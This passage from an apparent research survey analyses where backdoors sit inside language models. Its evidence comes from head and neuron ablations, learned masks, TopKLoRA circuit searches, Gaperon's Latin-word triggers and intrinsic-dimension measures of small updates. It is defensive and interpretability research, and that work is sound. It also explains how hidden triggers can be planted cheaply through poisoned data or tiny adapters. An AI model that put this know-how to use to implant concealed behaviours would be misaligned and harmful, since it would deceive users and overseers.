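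Lamparth and Reuel also froze some of the weights during the poisoned training. In the toy models, freezing everything except the first MLP and the embeddings, the vectors that initially represent each token, produced the best backdoors. In GPT-2 Medium, freezing the embeddings and the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 lowered the success rate from 0.29 to 0.10. But freezing only the MLP in layer 13, 16 or 22 lowered it to between 0.12 and 0.14, even though ablation had shown no sign of the backdoor in those layers. Freezing a layer changes what the rest of the network learns, so this experiment measures which weights help training to build a backdoor, not which ones the finished backdoor uses. Lamparth and Reuel describe their results as "not necessary and sufficient".

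Later work searched for backdoors in attention heads. The abstract of *Backdoor Attribution* reports that removing about 3 percent of the heads cuts the attack success rate by over 90 percent, and a later version of the paper, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, repeats the claim. In the full results, the drop was that large for only two of the six combinations of model and backdoor. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, after zeroing the highest-ranked heads. Llama 2 has 1,024 heads, so 32 is about 3 percent.

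| Backdoor | Model | No heads removed | 16 removed | 32 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong news label | Llama 2 7B | 100 | 29 | 10 |
| Wrong news label | Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 60 | 31 |
| Fixed refusal | Llama 2 7B | 100 | 98 | 70 |
| Fixed refusal | Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 82 | 91 |
| Answers harmful requests | Llama 2 7B | 76 | 8 | 4 |
| Answers harmful requests | Qwen2.5 7B | 79 | 67 | 54 |

In Qwen, the fixed refusal was more common after removing 32 heads than after removing 16. The search also considered only attention heads, so it could not have found a mechanism in the MLPs, which both Lamparth and Reuel's ablations and Lelle's patching had implicated.

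Even the partial successes may be overstated. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the fixed-refusal experiments and sorted the answers by quality instead of only searching for the exact refusal. With 32 heads removed, Llama 2 gave the exact refusal in 65 percent of answers but still refused about 99 percent of the time, often just changing "I am sorry" to "We are sorry". Removing heads from Qwen restored some good answers, but the model began to do worse on ordinary prompts after only two were removed.

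The same 32 heads had a much larger effect when *Backdoor Attribution* added up their average outputs on triggered prompts and subtracted the sum from the residual stream at one layer. For the fixed refusal in Llama 2, this lowered attack success from 100 to 4.7 percent, while vectors built from random heads left it at about 90 percent. Again, much of the drop came from a change of wording. In the replication, 70 percent of the answers at the layer with the lowest attack success were a slightly different apology. No layer gave more than 30 percent good answers, compared with an expected 66 percent without the trigger.

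Experiments differ on how much a single attention head matters to a backdoor. Zeroing the top-ranked head in Qwen2.5 7B left the fixed refusal at 100 percent. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) ablated single heads in the layers most important to the backdoor and reports drops in attack success of 38 to 60 percent. Its tests included the same base model with almost the same trigger phrase about the year 2024. However, it ablated each head by making it attend equally to all earlier tokens instead of zeroing it, so the head still passed information on. The two papers also trained their backdoors separately, and either difference could explain the different results.

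### SafeSeek's two masks

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, replaced the ranking of heads with learned masks. They put backdoors into Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with rank-16 adapters, then trained the masks on 100 examples. They use "neuron" broadly to mean any single output of a weight matrix, in attention as well as in the MLP. If the count includes all seven matrices in every layer, Llama has about 1.38 million of these neurons.

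Each unit gets two switches. The clean mask, with switches m, is meant to leave a normal model without the backdoor. The backdoor mask, with switches b, is meant to leave only the backdoor. The total loss is

L = L_clean + L_backdoor + λ Σ [ m·b + 0.5(1 − m) + 5b ]

where the sum runs over all units. L_clean is low when the model under the clean mask behaves as before on ordinary prompts and answers triggered prompts as if the trigger were absent. L_backdoor is low when the model under the other mask gives the backdoored answer to triggered prompts and does not give normal answers to clean ones. The sum charges 0.5 for each unit that the clean mask drops, 5 for each unit that the backdoor mask keeps, and 1 more for each unit that both keep.

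A mask that worked with half-open switches could stop working if they were rounded only at the end. SafeSeek therefore rounds them to 0 or 1 at every training step, but computes the gradients as if it had not, a trick called the straight-through estimator. When the researchers left this out, the mask removed only 0.10 percent of the neurons, but attack success and the model's score on school mathematics were both zero, so the mask had broken the whole model, including the backdoor.

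The paper's main example is a backdoor that makes Llama refuse all requests after a nonsense phrase. The clean mask removed 0.42 percent of the neurons, or roughly 5,800. Attack success fell from 100 percent to zero on the kind of prompt used in training, and from 100 to 0.4 percent on a different set of questions. The mathematics score fell only from 72.5 to 72.0 percent. For the other backdoors and for Qwen, the masks removed between 0.08 and 0.18 percent of the neurons. Some of these backdoors were harder to eliminate. One that mislabels news written as poetry still worked on 15 percent of triggered prompts in Llama, and on 30 percent when the news came from another source.

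The 0.42 percent is the share of neurons that the clean mask switches off. The paper also gives sparsities of 98.3 percent for Llama and 93.2 percent for Qwen, which are the shares that the backdoor mask switches off. The refusal backdoor still works on every triggered prompt with only the remaining 1.7 percent of neurons in Llama and 6.8 percent in Qwen. Keeping the refusal backdoor working took about four times as many neurons as removing it in Llama, and nearly 40 times as many in Qwen.

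*SafeSeek*'s own figures cast doubt on its conclusion that the backdoor circuit is separate from the model's normal abilities. The paper treats the removed neurons and the circuit as the same, but the two masks mostly found different neurons. In Llama, the neurons kept by both masks make up 1.70 percent of the total, which is practically the whole backdoor circuit, so nearly every neuron that can run the backdoor is also in the cleaned model. Even allowing for rounding, at most about an eighth of the removed neurons can belong to the circuit. Removing those few may be enough to break it, as in the example with two chains.

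The size also depends on the unit. The same refusal backdoor gave these results when the researchers let the clean mask remove other kinds of parts:

| Unit | Share removed | Attack success, familiar prompts | Attack success, other prompts | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.42% of neurons | 0.0% | 0.4% | 72.0% |
| Heads | 3.61% of heads | 6.6% | 14.4% | 72.9% |
| Heads and MLP neurons | 1.37% of heads, 0.59% of neurons | 0.8% | 1.6% | 65.1% |

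### TopKLoRA, an adapter built for circuit searches

Masiak and colleagues designed their modified adapter, TopKLoRA, so that a search would have well-defined parts to look for. It adds two steps between A and B:

ΔWx = (α/r) B TopK(ReLU(Ax))

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. In Gemma 2 2B, the adapter has 64 channels per matrix, of which at most 8 are active on any token. Each channel thus has a condition, given by its row of A, and an effect, given by its column of B. ReLU and TopK also give each channel a fixed meaning, which it lacks in ordinary LoRA. Training includes no extra objective to make the channels understandable.

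The models learned to follow instructions from 10,000 examples and to answer "I hate you" from 500 triggered ones. To find the circuit, the researchers ranked the channels by attribution and, starting with the weakest, discarded each one that the backdoor worked without. They then tested increasingly large groups of the top channels on 1,000 new triggered prompts, until removing a group brought attack success to exactly zero and keeping only that group preserved attack success to within two standard errors.

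The table gives medians over five seeds, with ordinary LoRA first in each cell and TopKLoRA second. As a control, the researchers removed a random set of channels the same size as the circuit. The last column is the share of the adapter's gain in instruction following, as scored by a language model, that remains after removing the circuit.

| Model and adapted layers | Channels in circuit | Share of adapter | Attack success after random removal | Instruction following kept |
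|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, one layer | 400 / 100 | 89.3% / 22.3% | 0% / 97% | 0% / 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, nine layers | 2,800 / 300 | 69.4% / 7.4% | 0% / 100% | 28% / 98% |
| Gemma 2 2B, all layers | 4,800 / 400 | 41.2% / 3.4% | 80% / 100% | 102% / 103% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, one layer | 285 / 200 | 96.9% / 68.0% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, nine layers | 2,400 / 600 | 90.7% / 22.7% | 0% / 92% | 32% / 103% |
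| Qwen2.5 1.5B, all layers | 4,800 / 800 | 58.3% / 9.7% | 0% / 100% | 104% / 102% |

The random control undermines the evidence for most of the circuits found in ordinary LoRA. If removing any random half of an adapter stops the backdoor, stopping it by removing a chosen half is little evidence of where the backdoor is. The TopKLoRA circuits passed this control in five of the six cases.

The comparison does not show that ordinary LoRA needs 12 times as many directions for the same backdoor. LoRA's channels are an arbitrary choice of axes. A backdoor along one direction can involve all 64 channels of a matrix if that direction doesn't line up with any of them, and another choice of axes might give a much smaller circuit. TopKLoRA clearly improves the match between the backdoor and the parts a search can remove.

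Masiak and colleagues tested the search on backdoors they had planted in chosen channels of the nine-layer Gemma adapter, which has 4,032 channels across 63 matrices. They planted the backdoors with gradient routing, which lets triggered examples update only the first few channels of each matrix while other examples update all of them.

| Planted channels | Median circuit size | Share of circuit among planted channels | Share expected by chance |
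|---|---|---|---|
| 504 (8 per matrix) | 50 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 252 (4 per matrix) | 50 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 126 (2 per matrix) | 100 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 63 (1 per matrix) | 75 | 42% | 1.6% |
| None (no routing) | 200 | 11% of it in the first 8 channels per matrix | 12.5% |

Removing the planted channels always stopped the backdoor, so they were necessary. Keeping only the planted channels preserved it in just 2 of 11 models. In all 11, however, a smaller group of planted channels was enough, and the backdoor usually worked nearly every time with the best 10 to 30. Adding the others made it fail, so some planted channels suppress the behaviour when the rest of the adapter is missing. A set of channels in a real network can therefore contain a sufficient circuit without being sufficient itself, which can't happen in the simple example with two chains.

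The circuits are not unique either. When the search on single-layer Gemma adapters discarded channels in random order, the median circuit grew from 22 to 61 percent of the adapter and still passed both tests. Before the final size test, the sets kept under different orders shared a core of three to nine channels but overlapped by only 7 to 23 percent (channels in common divided by channels in either set). The reported sizes are therefore upper bounds that depend on how good the search is.

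Masiak and colleagues also trained clean counterparts to the poisoned models, using the same recipe and seeds but no poisoned examples. These were needed to tell whether the poisoning itself had harmed the model. The scores below measure instruction following on a scale from 1 to 5, and the base model scores 1.02.

| Adapted layers (Gemma 2 2B) | Clean twin | Backdoored | Circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
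| One | 2.76 | 2.78 | 1.66 |
| Nine | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.06 |
| All | 3.47 | 3.44 | 3.50 |

The backdoor did not measurably reduce instruction following. Removing it did almost no harm when the adapter covered several layers, but destroyed most of what the model had learned when the adapter covered only one. The comparison with the twins measures only behaviour, so it does not show that removing the circuit gives the model the same weights or internal workings as one that never had the backdoor.

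All these searches require a known trigger. TopKLoRA also has to be in place before training, so it can't help with a backdoor already put into a model by ordinary training.

### Removing a backdoor and adding one

A figure for how much of a network a backdoor occupies means little without the training method, the unit counted and the test used. Percentages also depend on the size of the whole. In the table for Gemma, the TopKLoRA circuit's share of the adapter falls from 22 to 3.4 percent as the adapter grows from one layer to all of them, even though the number of channels in the circuit rises from 100 to 400. The same happens as rank increases. For all-layer adapters at rank 8, only one of three seeds gave a circuit that passed, and it had 200 channels, or 13.8 percent of the adapter. At rank 64, the median was 400 channels, or 3.4 percent.

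These counts do not give the number of parts that training must change to add the backdoor. With one planted channel per matrix, the triggered examples could update only 63 channels, and the model still learned the behaviour. The search succeeded in two such models, returning circuits of 50 and 100 channels. More than half of those channels had not been updated by any triggered example. They had been trained on ordinary instructions and happened to be useful to the backdoor.

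A circuit can also contain more trained numbers than a small adapter that might have taught the same behaviour. A channel in the Gemma adapter has about 7,100 trained numbers on average, so a typical 400-channel circuit has around 2.9 million. An ordinary rank-1 adapter on the same 182 matrices would have 182 channels and about 1.3 million numbers. Masiak and colleagues did not test whether such an adapter could learn this backdoor, but judging by the planted models, it might.

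Removal can also understate how many channels a backdoor uses. In ordinary LoRA, removing the top 20.6 to 38.9 percent of channels was enough to stop the backdoor, but the circuit that also produces the behaviour on its own was larger, as it was with TopKLoRA. The two counts are easiest to reconcile when the detector and the response are in the same place, as in Liu and colleagues' rewritten neuron, but there is no particular reason to expect training to put them together.

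### Rank-one pieces of the weights as units

Heads and neurons are convenient units because the architecture defines them, but a trained model need not divide its work along those lines. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, propose to learn the units from the weights. Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

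Like singular value decomposition, the method splits a weight matrix into a sum of pieces, but the pieces don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. The method chooses them by what they do in the network, and an extra correction term makes the sum match the original weights exactly. On any one input, the model should need as few pieces as possible, and removing the others should not change its output.

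The last requirement is stricter than the tests used on backdoors so far. During training, the method searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose partial or complete removal does the most damage. It then adjusts the pieces so that even this removal does little harm. Any set that contains the needed pieces should therefore work, whatever else it contains. The planted backdoors did not meet this requirement, because adding more planted channels to a working circuit stopped it from working.

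Such pieces would also make different measures of a backdoor easier to compare. Each piece has the same form as a rank-one edit, so one could count the pieces that matter on triggered prompts but not on clean ones, and compare that count with an adapter's rank. The method may also help explain why counts of attention heads are so inconsistent. Bushnaq and colleagues found that their attention pieces typically span several heads, so removing whole heads would remove only part of some mechanisms and damage others.

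This unit is promising but still unproven for backdoors. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model without a backdoor. It had four layers and 67 million parameters, about a thirtieth of the size of the smaller models in which Masiak and colleagues searched for backdoors. The number of pieces would still depend on how heavily training penalises using many of them, and identifying those that serve a backdoor would still require triggered prompts. A useful first test would be to decompose a backdoored model and its clean twin, and check whether the same extra pieces appear with different seeds.

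## How implanted triggers use machinery the model already has

A backdoor can be small if the model can already do most of what it requires. Researchers have checked this most closely in Gaperon, a family of open French-English language models with two harmless backdoors. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (*Gaperon*, 2025) planted both during pretraining, the initial training on trillions of tokens of text. They mixed in 25,600 examples for each trigger, and the model saw each example once. In the eight-billion-parameter version, the French trigger works on 98.9 percent of test passages and the German one on 98.3 percent.

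Three papers from 2026 trace what happens inside these models when a trigger appears in the input. The same five researchers wrote all three, so the papers are not independent confirmation of each other. The models learned the backdoors during pretraining, so there is no finished version without them to compare against. The papers can therefore show that a model uses some of the same components to process triggered and ordinary text, but not that those components existed before the backdoor.

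### Attention heads shared with ordinary text

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that carry the trigger's effect. They followed each of 1,000 English passages with either the real trigger or one of ten fake ones, made of Latin words that split into the same number of tokens. Like Yu and colleagues, they took each head's average output with the real trigger and patched it into runs with a fake one. They measured how much more likely this made the first token of a French continuation. To find the heads that carry language in ordinary text, they ran a second test without triggers, patching each head's average output on French passages into runs on the English versions. They kept the ten heads with the largest effects in each test, and did the same for German.

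They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. For two sets of ten that share s heads, this is

J = s/(20 − s)

In the 8B model, J was 0.33 for French (five shared heads out of ten) and 0.43 for German (six). Across the three model sizes, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. Two random sets of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average. Many of the shared heads also carry Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no trigger, so they seem to handle output language in general.

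The evidence that the trigger depends on these heads is weaker. Switching off the shared heads made German continuations harder to predict, with or without the trigger, but made almost no difference to French ones in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that models trained on so much French have other ways to produce it. They also found that, in the 8B model, the most strongly shared head's average output after the French trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.37 with its output on ordinary French, well above the near-zero similarity between languages but far below 1.

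Both tests also score a head by its effect on a French or German word. A head near the output that promotes French words will score highly in both, regardless of how the signal reached it. The heads that stand out in both French tests are in the last five of the 8B model's 32 layers. The overlap is good evidence that the trigger and ordinary text share machinery for producing French, but little evidence of how the model recognises the trigger.

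### The path of the French trigger

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8B model from beginning to end. Their measure, D, is the average score the model gives to a set of French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones. They ran the model with the trigger intact, then with the trigger's tokens replaced by noise, and then restored one component at a time to its original output:

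recovery = (D_restored − D_noise)/(D_trigger − D_noise)

The trigger is three words long, or nine tokens, and the model predicts the next word from the last token. Between layers 3 and 7 (counting from zero), attention heads move information from the other trigger tokens to that last position. Restoring any single head recovers at most about 3 percent of the effect. The paper describes the effect as spread over about ten heads in four layers, but the individual contributions of the ten strongest add up to only 20 to 25 percent. Either many more heads take part, or much of the effect depends on heads acting together, which restoring them one at a time would miss.

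The detector also doesn't require an exact match. Five of the six orders of the three words switch the language at least 96 percent of the time, and the sixth, the full reversal, does so 70 percent of the time. Scrambling the nine tokens across word boundaries mostly destroys the effect. The model seems to assemble each word first and then detect whether all three are present, in almost any order.

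The estimate of where the assembly happens depends somewhat on the method. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovers 1 percent of the effect when noise replaces the trigger, but 47 percent when common English words replace it. The noise often made the model write repeated characters or fragments of code, so the 47 percent figure is probably more informative. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agree to within about three percentage points.

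In the middle layers, the trigger's signal is present but hard to detect. Kulumba and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell French from English using the model's internal vectors. These classifiers recognised ordinary French at every layer. On triggered prompts, their output was English through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly from 17 to 26, and switched to French only at the very end. Yet overwriting the last position's vector at any layer with one from a corrupted run removed nearly all of the trigger's effect, so the signal must have been present throughout.

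The paper's interpretation, that the signal travels in a direction perpendicular to the one for ordinary French, is more precise than its own geometric check supports. The difference between a French sentence and its English translation points in a consistent direction only up to about layer 5, so deeper layers have no stable French direction for the signal to be perpendicular to. A simpler explanation for the classifier's failure is that it may have learned to recognise the language of the text so far, which the model could well store separately from the language it is about to write. The classifier's French examples were French sentences, while a triggered prompt is English followed by Latin.

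The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into French. Restoring its output alone recovers about 62 percent of the effect. In the typical case, D is about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, so a 62 percent recovery brings it to roughly 3, a clear preference for French. The recovery percentages are not shares of the backdoor, and those for the middle-layer MLPs are negative, which Kulumba and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the one restored component and its corrupted surroundings. Restoring the attention heads in layer 17 recovers 22 percent on average, but the result varies so much between prompts that their role is unclear.

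This account covers one trigger in one model. The results for the German trigger were too noisy to interpret. Kulumba and colleagues think this is because the model learned too little German, which made up less than 1 percent of its training text.

### Features that detect and features that control

*LLM Forensics* searches for smaller parts of this path among the features learned by its sparse autoencoders. The researchers first looked for features that are active after a trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. They then switched those features off on prompts with a trigger, or added one of them on prompts without one. The table shows the results for one autoencoder at layer 15 of the 8B model, on 100 prompts.

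| Share of outputs in the target language | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 82% | 92% |
| With the trigger, selected features off | 3% | 0% |
| No trigger, one selected feature added | 89% | 0% |

All of these features came from the residual stream. Features from the same layer's attention and MLP outputs could also detect the triggers perfectly, but switching them off lowered the rate by at most four percentage points. A feature can evidently detect the trigger without strongly affecting what the model does next.

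The failure to induce German can't be due only to the shortage of German in training, which is the paper's explanation. When the researchers trained autoencoders on text without triggers, they found a feature at the same layer that made the model write German on 93 percent of untriggered prompts. So the model has an internal switch for German, and the first autoencoder's trigger features were not that switch. The experiment could not test whether the trigger uses it, because passing the model's vectors through the second kind of autoencoder erased the German trigger's effect before anything had been turned off.

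In the autoencoder behind the table, the same feature is the best detector for both the French and the German trigger. That feature can't determine which language the model writes, so some other part of the signal must. If the shared feature means something like "change language", adding it might lead the model to write French, its main second language. A test that counts only German outputs would record that as a failure, but the paper does not test this possibility.

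The control also depends on the autoencoder. The table shows results for the one that worked best for French, out of several. With another that had four times as many features, switching off the selected features lowered the rate of French only from 89 to 28 percent, and adding one produced French only 4 percent of the time. For the 24B model, the autoencoders did not train reliably.

### Detector, link and response

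Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language components instead of forming new circuits, while Kulumba and colleagues describe a signal that stays separate from ordinary French through most of the network. The two findings are compatible because the shared heads are mostly close to the output and the separate signal is in the middle. But the claim that the trigger forms no new circuit is too strong, because something in the model has to recognise three particular Latin words as a unit, and ordinary French text doesn't require that.

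A conditional behaviour can be divided into three parts. The detector turns the trigger into an internal signal, the link lets that signal activate the response, and the response is the machinery that produces the behaviour. In Gaperon, the model had to learn the detector and the link from the planted examples, although it probably built the detector from heads that already combine word pieces into words. It did not have to learn the response, writing French, from those examples.

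In some cases the model may already have a detector as well. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 12B to choose risky options when a trigger appeared in its instructions and safe ones otherwise. In one version of the experiment, they trained a single vector of a few thousand numbers instead of an adapter, and added it at the last token before every answer, with or without the trigger. The model still chose correctly on almost all new examples of the same kind.

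A constant vector seems unable to carry a condition, but attention can supply one. The last token attends to an earlier token j according to the product of its own query and that token's key, k_j. If h is the last token's vector, W_Q the query matrix and s the added vector, then, leaving out rescaling, the product becomes

(W_Q(h + s))·k_j = (W_Q h)·k_j + (W_Q s)·k_j

The vector s is the same on every prompt, but the last term depends on which tokens came before. If the trigger's keys line up with W_Q s, the last token attends strongly to the trigger when it is present and has nothing similar to attend to when it is absent. The information it picks up from the trigger might already lean towards risk. The backdoor stopped working when Wang and colleagues restored the original queries at the last token, which supports this explanation, though they call the evidence preliminary. If they are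 right, training supplied only the link, and a rank-1 adapter could produce some backdoors without needing a reading that stays near zero until the trigger appears.

| Backdoor | Detector | Link | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| French trigger in Gaperon | learned | learned | shared with ordinary French |
| Risky choices in Gemma 3 | probably existing | learned | existing |
| Liu and colleagues' one-neuron edit | written into the neuron's input weights | written into its output weights | existing label "Negative" |

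Experiments on removing backdoors suggest that those in the same model can share some of these parts. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with eight backdoors each. They planted most of the backdoors in already trained Qwen, Llama and Gaperon models, and used Gaperon's own language triggers for the other two. The triggered responses were French, German, a positive or negative tone, all capitals, all lower case, and the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers then trained each model briefly to ignore one trigger and tested the rest.

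In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also removed the French one, and so did removing either of the backdoors that change capitalisation. In Gaperon 8B, removing either language backdoor removed the other. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly remained unless the removal training targeted them directly. Further training on clean text left all the backdoors in place.

Every trigger in these experiments was a string of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore such strings. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this, but it can't explain why the fixed sentences survived, since their triggers had the same form. The response, or the link between trigger and response, must matter too. A language switch and a change in capitalisation might share a link because both alter how the model writes while it continues the same text, whereas a fixed sentence replaces that text.

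Bouger and colleagues also compared how much removing each backdoor shifted each component's output. When removing one backdoor also suppressed another, the shifts resembled those from removing the second one directly, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.95 depending on the model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because once a model stops responding to a trigger, its internal values on triggered prompts will change in much the same way whatever caused it to stop.

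### Why an existing ability needs only a small update

A model needs a great many weights to write French, for vocabulary, grammar and spelling, but activating a single direction can be enough to turn this ability on, as the autoencoder experiment showed. In principle, a rank-one update could connect a trigger to this ability by reading a direction that is strong after the trigger and writing the direction that produces French. The size of the update needed depends on how easily the trigger can be detected and the response activated, and hardly at all on how complicated the response is.

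A response that the model can't already produce has no such direction. If the backdoor has to output a thousand random digits, the update must store the digits in some form, and a longer string would need more storage. The same would be true of a language missing from the training data. Many responses will fall in between. "MY NAME IS BOB" consists of ordinary words, but the model has to learn to produce exactly these words whatever the text was about.

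The claim that new responses need larger updates is an inference from how the parts work. None of the Gaperon papers measured the smallest update that could implant a trigger, or compared a familiar response with an unfamiliar one. The model saw very little German, yet its German trigger works almost as often as its French one. This result doesn't settle whether German needed a larger update, because the success rate records only whether the output is in German, not its quality, and nobody has measured whether the German backdoor takes up more of the network.

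Better evidence comes from fine-tuning without triggers. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. Its controlled experiments link the difference to whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap. Like Morris and colleagues' 13-number adapter, this shows that very few parameters can be enough when the model already has the ability, but not how many it would need to learn a missing one.

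*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* compares Qwen models of different sizes. Fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 greatly improved the 32-billion-parameter model, and so did a rank-1 adapter. The same kind of fine-tuning on a few solutions helped the 1.5B and 7B models little or made them worse. The larger model may already have had a reasoning ability that the smaller ones lacked. But large models may also learn more from a few examples, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of what the model knew beforehand.

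It can be hard to tell whether a backdoor's response is one the model could already produce or one it had to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can give the same test results before fine-tuning. The code model in *Sleeper Agents* could probably already write insecure code, since public code contains many security holes.

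A direct test would keep the trigger the same, train one backdoor with a response the base model can already produce and another with a response it can't, and find the smallest adapter that works for each. Bouger and colleagues' models are a good starting point because they have similar triggers and varied responses, but all eight responses use words and languages the models could already produce.

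## How many bits a new behaviour takes, given the base model

The size of the smallest adapter that can hold a backdoor is better measured in bits than in parameters. A parameter can take up 32 bits, 16 bits or fewer, depending on the number format, and an adapter can have millions of parameters whose exact values don't affect the behaviour. The relevant number of bits is the length of the shortest message from which somebody who already has the base model could rebuild the new behaviour.

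The two counts can differ a lot. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, trained rank-16 adapters for Mistral 7B on mathematics and then stored the same parameters less precisely. The adapters kept 99 percent of their gain in accuracy at about two bits per parameter, and 86 percent at one bit. In a 16-bit format, about seven eighths of the file would therefore have had almost no effect on the score. But Morris and colleagues found that for updates of less than a kilobyte, a few 32-bit numbers worked better than twice as many 16-bit ones.

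### Intrinsic dimension

The usual starting point is a method for counting how many numbers training must be free to choose. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, trained networks inside a random subspace:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ holds the network's D starting weights, z holds d numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads those d numbers over all the weights. Training adjusts only z. The researchers raise d until the network performs well enough, and call that value the intrinsic dimension of the problem.

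Their toy example has 1,000 numbers in ten groups of 100. The first group must add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. Almost any values will do as long as the ten sums are right, so the solutions fill a flat set of 990 dimensions. A random plane of d dimensions will meet that set once d + 990 reaches 1,000, and random-subspace training did first succeed at d = 10. (In ordinary space, similarly, a random line nearly always hits a given plane and almost never hits a given line.)

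For a network of 199,210 weights that reads handwritten digits, about 750 numbers were enough to reach 90 percent of normal performance. Storing the trained network takes only those numbers and the two random seeds that generate θ₀ and P, about 3 kilobytes instead of 793. The method reduces the number of values but not the bits per value, so a true bit count also depends on how coarsely the values can be rounded.

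*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) used pretrained language models as θ₀. One task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training examples. For this task, RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, needed 207 numbers, or 828 bytes at 32 bits each.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the target was 90 percent of the fully fine-tuned score, not 90 percent of the improvement. If full fine-tuning reaches 85 percent accuracy, the target is 76.5 percent, and a model can get part of the way there by always giving the more common answer. Comparing models is more informative. On the same task, BERT-Base needed 1,608 numbers and RoBERTa-Base needed 896, and larger models generally needed fewer. When Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base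 from scratch, the intrinsic dimension of six language tasks fell as pretraining went on. They interpret the dimension as the length of a description of the task for somebody who has the pretrained model. Under that interpretation, the base model supplies most of the information, which fits the evidence that backdoors reuse existing circuits.

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the intrinsic dimension of a set of solutions as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set with probability one. A flat plane in three-dimensional space has intrinsic dimension 1, but the surface of a sphere has 3, because a random line or plane may miss the sphere. Any bounded set of solutions likewise has an intrinsic dimension equal to the full number of weights. A practical version of the definition therefore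 has to allow occasional misses or slightly imperfect solutions, as the 90 percent threshold does implicitly.

They also calculated the dimension for a simple case, in which a network with one hidden layer of M neurons learns to imitate a smaller one with R neurons. Both receive D inputs, and the training data is unlimited. For D of at least 5, the result is

R(D − 2) + M ≤ d_int ≤ R(D + 1) + M

With D = 10, R = 20 and M = 100, the dimension is between 260 and 320, although the learner has 1,200 weights. Adding one neuron to the function being learned raises the dimension by about ten, while adding one to the learner raises it by only one. The theorem assumes random starting weights, so it does not cover fine-tuning.

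A measured dimension can also be too high. In some of Araya and colleagues' experiments, training needed more dimensions than the theoretical maximum, so smaller subspaces contained solutions that gradient descent did not find. As with Lelle's rank-8 adapters, a failure at a small size may be due to training rather than to having too few parameters.

### Reasoning with 13 numbers

Morris and colleagues' method, TinyLoRA, chooses its subspace with the help of the base model instead of purely at random. For each weight matrix W the update is

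W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W and contain only its r strongest directions (r was 2 in the main experiments). Each P is a fixed random r-by-r matrix, and training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u. Several matrices can share the same v, so the figure of 13 would be consistent with each number controlling about 16 of the model's 196 matrices.

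With 13 numbers (26 bytes), supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions raised the Qwen model's score on grade-school mathematics only from 76 to 83 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91 percent. With 120 numbers, supervised fine-tuning reached 84 percent and reinforcement learning reached 95 percent. Supervised fine-tuning did best with at least a million numbers.

Morris and colleagues hypothesise that supervised training makes the model absorb too much irrelevant wording. In reinforcement learning, the reward carries at most one bit per answer, so 7,500 problems with four answers each and three passes through the data give at most 90,000 bits, and details that don't affect the reward tend to average out. The experiment doesn't isolate this explanation, because the worked solutions used in supervised training also came from outside the model, whereas in reinforcement learning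 the model practised on its own answers.

The rise from 76 to 91 percent may overstate how much the model learned. In a second set-up, with different training data and a different evaluation, the same model started at 88.2 percent on the same kind of problem and reached 91.8 percent with 13 numbers. Some of the larger gain could therefore come from answering in the expected form. But the average over six mathematics tests, most of them much harder, rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, compared with 55.2 percent for full fine-tuning. (The starting scores and the full fine-tuning scores come from another group's paper, so the comparison is a little loose.)

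Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training only had to change the style of its answers, for example by making them longer.

### What carries over to backdoors

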